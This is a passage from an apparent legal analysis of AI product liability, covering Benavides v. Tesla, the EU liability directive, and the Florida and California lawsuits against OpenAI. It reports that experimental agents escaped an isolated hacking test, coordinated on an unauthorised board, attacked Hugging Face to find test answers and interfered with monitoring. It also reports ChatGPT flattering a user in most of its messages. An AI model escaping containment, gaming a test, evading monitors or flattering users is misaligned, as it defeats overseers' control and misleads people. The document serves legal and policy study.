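A filter is the easiest of these to test after an accident, because an expert can feed it the exact reply that hurt someone. With a retrained model, the expert can only estimate how often it would have written something similar. If the alternative is an earlier version of the product, the company can hardly call it impractical, having already sold it. This is why the comparison between old and new versions of ChatGPT is so useful to Alice Carrier's family.

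### A filter that also blocks harmless conversations

In this invented example, a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 20 of every million conversations. A filter would cut that to 5 but also block 2,000 harmless conversations per million. One dangerous reply in 100 leads to a serious injury, which costs $1 million on average.

The filter prevents 15 dangerous replies per million conversations, which saves an average of $150,000. Running it costs $10,000. If each blocked user loses $5 worth of help, the blocking costs another $10,000. The filter therefore saves $130,000 more than it costs, and a jury that weighed risks against benefits, much as a judge would under the Hand formula, should find the chatbot defective without it.

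That result depends heavily on who the blocked users are. Suppose one in 10,000 of them had asked a question whose answer would have prevented a $1 million injury, such as whether a child who has swallowed a battery needs to go to hospital. The blocking would then cause an extra $200,000 of harm per million conversations, and the filter would do more harm than good. A company is unlikely to know this rate, because people don't report their injuries to a chatbot that refused to answer them.

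With the original numbers, the two tests could lead to different results:

| What the company sold | Consumer-expectations test | Risk-utility test |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot without the filter | The user wins if the reply was worse than people expect | The user probably wins, because the filter was worth having |
| The chatbot with the filter | The user can still win, because the reply that hurt her was just as bad | The user probably loses unless she can suggest a further improvement |

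The risk-utility test gives the company a clearer reason to install the filter, because installing it will usually protect the company from liability. The consumer-expectations test is better for the few people the filter fails to protect.

The user of the unfiltered chatbot must also show that the filter would have protected her in particular. It stops 15 of 20 dangerous replies, so on those figures alone there is a 75% chance that it would have stopped hers, which is enough in a civil case. If the filter stopped only 8 of the 20, it would still save $80,000 at a cost of $20,000, but the chance that it would have protected any given injured user would be only 40%. With only the statistics as evidence, all of them would lose. They could avoid this problem by running the filter on their own saved conversations, if the company let them use it.

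### Why proof is harder with AI

An AI model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that in 2% of attempts, the symptom checker tells people with the woman's symptoms to rest. An expert who enters her symptoms 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing the bad advice. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.2%, but the company can then point out that the app was right 98% of the time. The woman needs to show that a better design would have been wrong less often.

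Testing cannot remove every error, because people can describe the same symptoms in endless ways. A company that tested its app thoroughly and still missed a rare failure may have a good defence. Its defence is much weaker if the failure affects a large and obvious group, such as women with heart disease.

Models also change after people start using them. In an ordinary product case, the defect must have existed when the product left the manufacturer. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers never leaves in that sense, and the developer may replace it several times before a trial. The injured person needs the version she used, the instructions the company gave it, and any information it stored about her. If her lawyers don't quickly ask the company to preserve these, they may have to test a different version.

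Finally, several companies may share responsibility for one answer. The symptom checker might have failed because the developer's model was poor, or because the app company passed on only the first symptom each user typed. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

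American courts have ways to hold a company further up the supply chain liable. Sharkey discusses a Supreme Court case about a company that sold turbines without asbestos. Another manufacturer's asbestos parts were later added, and the Court held that the turbine maker could still have a duty to warn. She suggests that the developer of an image generator might similarly have to warn people or add safeguards once it learns that customers are retraining the model to make sexual images of children. However, the turbine case came under maritime law, so state courts don't have to follow it.

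Plaintiffs therefore usually need expert witnesses. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled for Tesla against a woman who blamed a crash on her car's touchscreen. She offered only her own account, and the judge held that claims about complex software need expert evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026). Experts who can examine an AI model are expensive, so a lawyer may turn down a strong case if the injury is small.

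### Crashworthiness and malfunctions

Bryan Choi has warned that nobody can guarantee bug-free software, but he thinks companies can still be liable when software fails. In his 2019 article "Crashworthy Code", he borrows an idea from car accident law. In 1968 a federal appeals court let a driver sue General Motors after the steering column struck his head in a head-on collision. The company hadn't caused the collision, but because collisions are foreseeable, it had a duty to make the car reasonably safe in one and could be liable for injuries that a better design would have prevented.

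Choi would have courts treat software errors like collisions, which everyone knows will happen, and ask how well the product limits the damage. Suppose an AI model that controls an insulin pump orders 40 units instead of 4, and the patient suffers brain damage that costs $3 million. If a simple limit on dose size would have left her with only a $10,000 hospital stay, she could claim the remaining $2.99 million without having to explain why the model ordered 40 units.

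The symptom checker could have a similar safeguard, such as a fixed rule that sends anyone with certain symptoms to hospital whatever the model advises. An AI agent might need a person's permission before it deletes anything. The injured person would still have to show that the safeguard was worth having, but she would be arguing about ordinary engineering rather than the inner workings of a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand. Crashworthiness is less useful when a chatbot's words cause the harm directly, because there may be no later stage at which to limit the harm. But a company has many chances to step in when a conversation goes on for months.

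The malfunction doctrine is another way to prove a defect without explaining the model. A jury may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that usually results from one and the evidence doesn't point only to other causes. If a new car's brakes fail on the drive home from the dealer, the owner doesn't have to find the broken part. In *Djemil v. Tesla Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that people in Washington state can also use circumstantial evidence to prove a design defect when they can't get direct evidence. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a trial over whether software had made a woman's Toyota accelerate, although her experts could not identify the precise fault.

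This doctrine suits a delivery robot that drives into a wall better than a chatbot that gives a plausible wrong answer. Good doctors sometimes miss heart attacks, so one missed heart attack doesn't suggest the app is defective. A jury could infer a defect much more easily if the woman had typed "I think I'm having a heart attack" and the app had recommended an antacid. The New York touchscreen case also shows that a court may require an expert even when the plaintiff says a machine simply malfunctioned.

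### When users contribute to the harm

A defect legally causes an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it and the connection is close enough to justify liability. Companies often argue that the user's own decision broke the connection. That argument is weak when the decision was foreseeable, and weaker still when the product encouraged it. The woman with the symptom checker waited until morning because the app had suggested that she rest. If the app had told her to call an ambulance and she had gone to bed instead, the company would have a much better case. Claims over a suicide have traditionally been especially difficult because the death follows from the person's own decision, although the judge in *Garcia* let the claims in that case go ahead.

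Even if the woman proves the connection, a jury can divide the fault. If it values the damage to her heart at $600,000 and finds her 20% at fault because she didn't call a doctor, she will usually receive $480,000. In many states, a person who is mostly to blame for her own injury receives nothing. This could matter a lot in chatbot cases, because the injured person is often the user.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

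The best example so far of a jury dividing fault between a user and an automated system involves a car crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but didn't sound an alarm or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

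McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking and that he knew it was his job to watch the road. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla told owners in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the feature also worked on other roads. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot back on.

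The victims' lawyers proposed three alternative designs. The car could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, or braked for hazards outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them. It adds that a car designed to brake for objects beside the road will sometimes brake when nothing is in the way and may cause a crash behind it. This is the same kind of drawback as the filter's blocked conversations.

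The Chamber's argument is strongest for the braking feature. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product, and Tesla says no car in the world could have braked for a hazard like this one. But Cadillac had been selling a system with the other two features since 2017. Tesla's objection that the experts never found a 2019 car with all three features matters less if one or two of them would have kept McGee's eyes on the road.

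In a June 2025 order, Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial even though the experts could not tell whether the emergency brakes had failed by themselves or Autopilot had suppressed them. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, and held that an injury can have more than one legal cause, so the victims did not have to find a bug in the code.

Under Florida law, an inadequate warning usually can't be the cause of an injury if the user never read it, unless the manufacturer's own fault kept the user from reading it. In the claim about Tesla's warnings, the victims argued that Tesla had made its manual, which was available only on the car's touchscreen, too hard to reach. A chatbot company that hides its warnings in a long document could face the same argument.

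In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee was the only cause of the crash. It also objected that the jury had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

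Even if Tesla loses on fault, it may pay less. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The three states want the appeals court to base the cap on Tesla's own share of the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the punitive award.

The case also shows how much proof depends on access to data. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist. In a post-trial motion two months earlier, Tesla had called the dispute over the data a "sideshow".

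People who sue over chatbots can't count on similar verdicts. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so the jury had no reason to blame them. If McGee had been the one injured, and the jury had found him 67% responsible, a Florida law passed in 2023 would now bar him from recovering anything. Tesla had also promoted Autopilot boldly, saying in one advertisement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested that a jury might be more willing to blame a designer whose product came with promises of an autonomous future.

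### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) would make many of these steps easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day. It covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Since companies update chatbots constantly, courts will probably have to decide when each version first went on the market.

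A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product can keep learning after its release and what its intended users need. The injured person doesn't have to propose an alternative design, but she can't prove a defect only by showing that the company later released a better version.

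Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. A court can limit this disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, protect trade secrets, and order the company to present technical material in a form people can understand. This is a bigger change for much of Europe than it would be for the United States, where people already have broad rights to demand documents.

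The directive also tells courts to presume some of what the injured person would otherwise have to prove:

| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use |
| That the defect caused the harm | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
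| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and the injured person shows that a defect or the causal link is likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Conduct like Tesla's over the crash data could trigger the presumption for failing to disclose evidence, and the rule about obvious malfunctions works much like the American malfunction doctrine. The rule about excessive difficulty could help the woman with the symptom checker most, since her case depends on an opaque model. Having to show only that a defect is "likely" would be a real advantage in Germany, where judges normally want something close to certainty. It may add little in Ireland, where a claimant has to prove only that her case is more likely than not.

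Responsibility is also easier to assign. The maker of a defective component and the maker of the finished product can each be liable for the whole loss, so both the developer of the symptom checker's model and the company that sold the app could be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. None of these companies can use its terms of service to limit the injured person's rights. This would partly solve the problem in Tran's example, but the American developer might still avoid liability if it had released its model free of charge and outside any commercial activity.

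Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. If the *Benavides* jury had applied that rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so Tesla would have owed less in total.

Companies keep some important defences. One that could be valuable to AI developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. But the relevant time includes the whole period when the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a company that runs a model on its own servers would have to keep up with new research. It also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose from a later update, or from its failure to provide an update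 that the product needed to stay safe.

The directive covers a narrower range of losses than of products. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. People who lose only money get nothing under it, so it wouldn't have helped the bridal designer who relied on ChatGPT's contracts. Only human beings can claim compensation, which would rule out a company such as Hugging Face.

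### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to deal with some of these gaps. It would have applied to fault-based claims under each country's own law, which can cover more kinds of loss. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

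The attacks by AI agents in 2026 revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps that the withdrawal left, including who should be responsible for harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over new liability rules. One Green member remarked, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

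The new product rules already cover an exploding phone charger, and they would cover a symptom checker that met the same legal definition of defective. They would not help people like the Michigan claimants, whose losses were mainly financial. In Europe, those people would still have to prove fault under national law, without the help the withdrawn directive might have given them.

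## State lawsuits over the behaviour of OpenAI's models

At least ten American states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, mostly under consumer protection statutes. A state attorney general enforcing such a statute usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, whereas a person suing an AI company for compensation has to prove that its product injured her. Florida's suit is about how ChatGPT treats its users, and California's is about experimental models that attacked another company before OpenAI had released them. No court has yet tested the allegations in either case.

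### Florida's ten counts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Florida's complaint contains ten counts:

| Counts | Legal basis | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Florida's consumer protection statute | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, including collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
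| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | Too little safety testing, no adequate warnings, and reckless disregard of known dangers |
| 7–8 | Strict product liability | Defective design and failure to warn |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation (against OpenAI only) | A false assurance that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Harm to public health and safety throughout the state |

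Florida's statute is broader than Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under Florida case law, a practice can be unfair because it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". But the statute doesn't apply to claims for personal injury or death, which may be one reason the state added counts of negligence and product liability. Those counts normally compensate the person who was hurt, though, and many of the families in Florida's examples are already suing for themselves.

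The complaint describes both kinds of failure, products that don't work and products that work against their users. For the first, it cites a study in which two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to an AI model, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. For the second, it describes the case of Allan Brooks, who hadn't finished high school and came to believe that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. ChatGPT assured him that he wasn't imagining it and told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the conversations and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages.

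Florida calls this sycophancy a deliberate feature that keeps people talking and paying. OpenAI has described the flattering version of GPT-4o as a training mistake. Florida does not have to show that the sycophancy was deliberate to prove deception. Even the heavier penalty for "willful" violations, up to $10,000 each, requires only that OpenAI should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

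Some of the evidence in Florida's complaint is thin. The complaint relies heavily on newspaper articles and other people's lawsuits, and several of the studies it cites cover chatbots in general. To show that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, it cites Altman's remarks that AI might wipe out humanity, which are weak evidence that today's ChatGPT is defective. The allegations about testing are more specific. Florida says OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google release, cut months of safety testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Internal emails and launch records could confirm or disprove each claim.

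Florida wants penalties and damages, including punitive damages. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without parental consent.

### More states follow

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into ChatGPT, including a tool that estimates a user's age and gives a more protective version to anyone who might be a child. It added, "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back," according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). By early December, the Florida court did not appear to have ruled on any of the ten counts. The state was also conducting a criminal investigation over the shooting at Florida State University when it sued, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against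 OpenAI*.

Less than two weeks after Florida sued, OpenAI confirmed it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. They are suing under state consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

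The same approach has already worked against social media companies. Newsroom America reports that this approach won $942 million from Meta, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions an $18 billion settlement Meta agreed to over children's safety. Those sums give OpenAI a reason to take the suits seriously, although Meta's settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot's answers break the law.

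### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were looking for the test's answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

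The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but hadn't affected other models, data or applications that its customers use. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

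OpenAI and California therefore agree on much of what happened, but they disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it and whether it had told the public the truth about its precautions.

### California's two claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old and very general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, so, as under Section 5, the state doesn't have to prove intent. The other law lets the state sue to end a public nuisance.

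Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards from the models it was testing. In the weeks before the attack, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, including its published safety framework, which called for continuous monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

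Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI hadn't publicly disclosed roughly two-thirds of them. But it may have told investigators about minor escapes that it didn't consider worth publishing, and the complaint's opening account doesn't break the total down by severity. That account does describe some serious cases, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to interfere with its monitoring.

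Part of the suit is about the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

California wants a court order to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants civil penalties, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits are hard to define because an experimental model earns nothing during testing, but the state could argue that OpenAI saved money on safeguards or brought later products to market sooner.

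OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed out that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Other companies having the same problem isn't much of a legal defence, as the tugboat owners without radios found in 1932. But it is fair to ask why only OpenAI has been sued, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems.

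### What $2,500 per violation adds up to

California's civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The statute doesn't define a violation, so the total depends mostly on what the court decides to count. The calculations below are illustrations, and assume that both defendants are liable for the full amount:

| If each of these is one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
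| An incident that OpenAI didn't disclose | 53 | $265,000 |
| Any loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action by those agents during the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A Californian who saw a misleading safety claim | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

The number of actions comes from Headwaters Wire's report on the complaint. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI is worth over $850 billion. A $400,000 penalty would make no difference to a company of that size, but a $5 billion penalty would be noticeable.

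The agents' actions are easy to count, but their number is an odd measure of wrongdoing. If each action carried a penalty, an agent that tried one password a thousand times would cost OpenAI far more than one that broke in at the first attempt. Counting misleading statements, or the people they reached, fits a deception case better, and California courts have done something similar. In a suit over pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted about 275,000 deceptive communications by Johnson & Johnson, mostly brochures and other marketing materials, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. In 2022, an appeals court removed the spoken sales pitches from the count, for lack of evidence about what the salespeople had said, and upheld the remaining $302 million in penalties.

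Bonta would probably need similar evidence, such as how many Californians opened a web page that described OpenAI's safeguards. Very few people read about the security of test environments, so the number might be small. Florida's claims concern advertising that reached a much larger audience. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of a million users in Florida, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. But a judge can set a much lower amount per violation, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the total.

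### When a safety statement becomes a promise

Earlier cases against AI companies mostly concerned what a product could do, such as detect weapons or AI-written text. Florida and California also object to what OpenAI said about how its models behave and how it controls them. Some of these statements are much easier to test than others:

| Statement by OpenAI, as the states describe it | Evidence that might show it was false |
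|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" (Florida) | Budgets and internal decisions, but a court may consider the phrase too vague to be true or false |
| GPT-5 is like having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket (Florida) | Tests of its answers, though OpenAI will call this obvious exaggeration |
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" (Florida) | Conversations in which researchers pose as teenagers, and records of real ones |
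| OpenAI tests its models in secure environments with robust monitoring (California) | Network records, monitoring logs and the escapes themselves |

A computer security case suggests that a court might take claims over specific statements more seriously than claims over general praise. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds after Russian hackers had used its product to reach its customers. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, including claims about blog posts and press releases that praised the company's security in general terms. He let the agency pursue its claim about a website statement that specifically described the company's passwords and access controls, but the agency dropped the case in 2025. By the judge's reasoning, California's claim about monitoring is stronger than Florida's claim about OpenAI's mission.

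California may find it harder to show that OpenAI's statements were material to consumers. A parent choosing a homework helper would care whether ChatGPT is safe for teenagers but might not care how OpenAI isolates its experiments. A bank deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its systems would care a great deal about that isolation. The state could also argue that the public and its officials demanded less of OpenAI because they believed its assurances, though that is only indirectly related to an ordinary consumer's decision.

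A safety claim can be deceptive even if nobody knows how to align the model it describes. A judge only has to decide whether OpenAI was monitoring an agent as it had said it was, not whether the agent "wanted" to cheat on a test. Courts can therefore address alignment problems much more easily in a deception case than in a design defect case. But a company that openly admitted it couldn't control its experimental models wouldn't have deceived anyone, which limits what deception law can achieve. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring the largest developers to make promises about safety.

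### Harm to people who bought nothing

California's other legal theories don't require a false statement. The Unfair Competition Law applies to any business practice, and the attorney general can enforce it without identifying an injured customer. This matters because Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer, and the economic loss rule might block its own negligence claim if its losses were mostly staff time and investigation costs.

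The law still doesn't fit the facts well. Courts have applied it mainly to sales, advertising and competition, and they disagree about how to judge whether a practice is "unfair" outside those areas. Restitution is a particularly poor fit, since OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face. The state can also treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" business practice. The most obvious one is the law against hacking, but it generally requires intent, which is the problem the Hawley-Murphy bill tries to solve.

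For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to identify a public right that OpenAI interfered with, and the public has no such right to Hugging Face's servers. The California Attorney General's Office therefore argues more broadly that a future loss of control could endanger any service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. It adds that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

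California courts have been fairly receptive to such arguments. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay to make older houses safe. But the lead paint was still on the walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, so California must rely on the other incidents to show that a dangerous condition continues. OpenAI will probably reply that its new safeguards have ended that condition.

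California is better placed than Florida on the question of control. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected the state's opioid suit partly because Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled the pills once it had sold them. Against Florida, OpenAI can make a similar argument about a gunman who misuses ChatGPT, though a weaker one, since it still runs the chatbot. It can hardly make that argument against California, because the agents and the test were its own. Nuisance law may therefore apply more naturally to a model that a company is still testing than to one it has already sold, whereas product liability applies more naturally to products already sold.

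The breadth of these claims is also a reason for caution. Florida's complaint defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Almost any popular product annoys some people, so if a judge accepted that definition without a stricter test of what is unreasonable, an attorney general could choose which technology companies to sue with little guidance from the legislature. Dickinson's worry about biased enforcement seems justified here, even though officials from both parties have sued OpenAI.

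### Do these suits punish disclosure?

Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. Bonta uses its reports on the July attack, on its agents' interference with monitoring and on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. He also argues that the company's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks show it knew the danger. Florida similarly uses OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which disclosed that the model might give advice on committing crimes.

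A company's lawyers could conclude from this that searching its logs for escapes is a legal risk. If the company found and published 30 escapes, it would give the state evidence of all of them, but if it never looked, the state might learn only about the one that a victim reported. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models by searching its own transcripts, and other researchers learned from the results. A company that expected a lawsuit might have searched less thoroughly or written a vaguer report.

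The objection is weaker against the suit California actually brought. Bonta complains that OpenAI disclosed too little, and a rule that penalised only the 53 unpublished incidents would make disclosure more attractive. Ignorance would not protect a company that had promised to monitor its models either, because failing to look would break the promise. The objection is stronger against the nuisance claim, where every published incident helps to prove that the danger exists, however honest the company was about it.

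American aviation offers a compromise. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the event was an accident or a crime. A court or a settlement could similarly waive any extra penalty for AI incidents that a company reports promptly, and impose it in full for those the company conceals. Victims would still need the right to sue for their losses.

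### Orders a judge could enforce

A court order may matter more than money. Both states want a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates, but a judge can punish a company for disobeying an order only if the order makes clear what the company must do. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a "reasonable" data security programme, because the court found that standard too vague to enforce. The FTC's later security orders have been more specific.

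An order about model behaviour could easily have the same defect. These examples are invented, since neither state has published a detailed draft:

| Possible order | Could a judge tell whether OpenAI had obeyed? |
|---|---|
| Never train a model that deceives people | No. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, and experts would disagree about what counts |
| Use reasonable safeguards during tests | Only after arguing about "reasonable", as in the LabMD case |
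| Keep hacking tests off the internet | Yes, from network records |
| Report every escape to the state within three days | Mostly, if the order defines an escape, although the state might not find out about hidden ones |
| Keep ChatGPT's dangerous replies to teenagers below a fixed rate | Yes, with an agreed test, but OpenAI might train the model to pass that test |

The orders a court could enforce mostly concern the conduct of OpenAI's staff rather than the behaviour of its models. An order to keep tests offline would have directly addressed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could hardly call it impractical after announcing tighter internet restrictions. But such an order would do nothing about sycophancy. Florida asks the court to ban features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use", which is about as vague as "reasonable" security. A judge could more easily order age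 checks or a clear warning, and either would raise fewer First Amendment concerns than dictating ChatGPT's answers.

California already had some supervision over OpenAI. When Bonta cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The committee did not prevent the attack in July, possibly because its job was to review models while the failure was in OpenAI's testing environment, or because an internal committee isn't independent enough.

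Judges have supervised complicated software before. From 2002 to 2011, Microsoft operated under an antitrust judgment that gave a committee of three outside experts access to its source code and staff. The committee investigated complaints and checked whether the company complied, so the judge didn't have to understand Windows. A similar committee could inspect OpenAI's test environments and count its incidents.

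A three-expert committee overseeing OpenAI would have more to read than Microsoft's did. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. Three experts couldn't read the records of 1,200 agents by hand either, so they would need their own AI monitors and a way to check that those monitors weren't missing the behaviour the court had ordered OpenAI to prevent.

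## State bills that would make AI companies liable

The states suing OpenAI are using statutes that legislators wrote long before chatbots existed. In 2026 state legislators proposed bills that would settle some disputed questions in advance, such as whether a chatbot is a product and whether liability should depend on how careful its maker was. Most of these bills have stalled. Of the bills listed here, only California's AB 316 is law, and it makes the smallest change to liability.

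| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 5044 | Make chatbots products and their providers strictly liable | In the House Rules Committee |
| New Jersey A5607 | The same, with added privacy rules | In the Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| Maryland HB 1250 and SB 827 | Much the same, with added privacy rules | Lapsed after hearings in March |
| Maryland HB 712 | Create a product liability claim for AI, based on fault | Lapsed after a hearing in February |
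| Georgia SB 488 | Let injured minors bring strict liability claims over generative AI | Does not appear to have passed |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Make developers pay when their AI does something that would be a civil wrong or a crime if a person did it | Set aside for further study in March |
| Illinois SB 3368 | Stop companies from disclaiming liability for a chatbot's bad information | In a Senate subcommittee |
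| California AB 316 | Bar the defence that an AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |

### Declaring chatbots to be products

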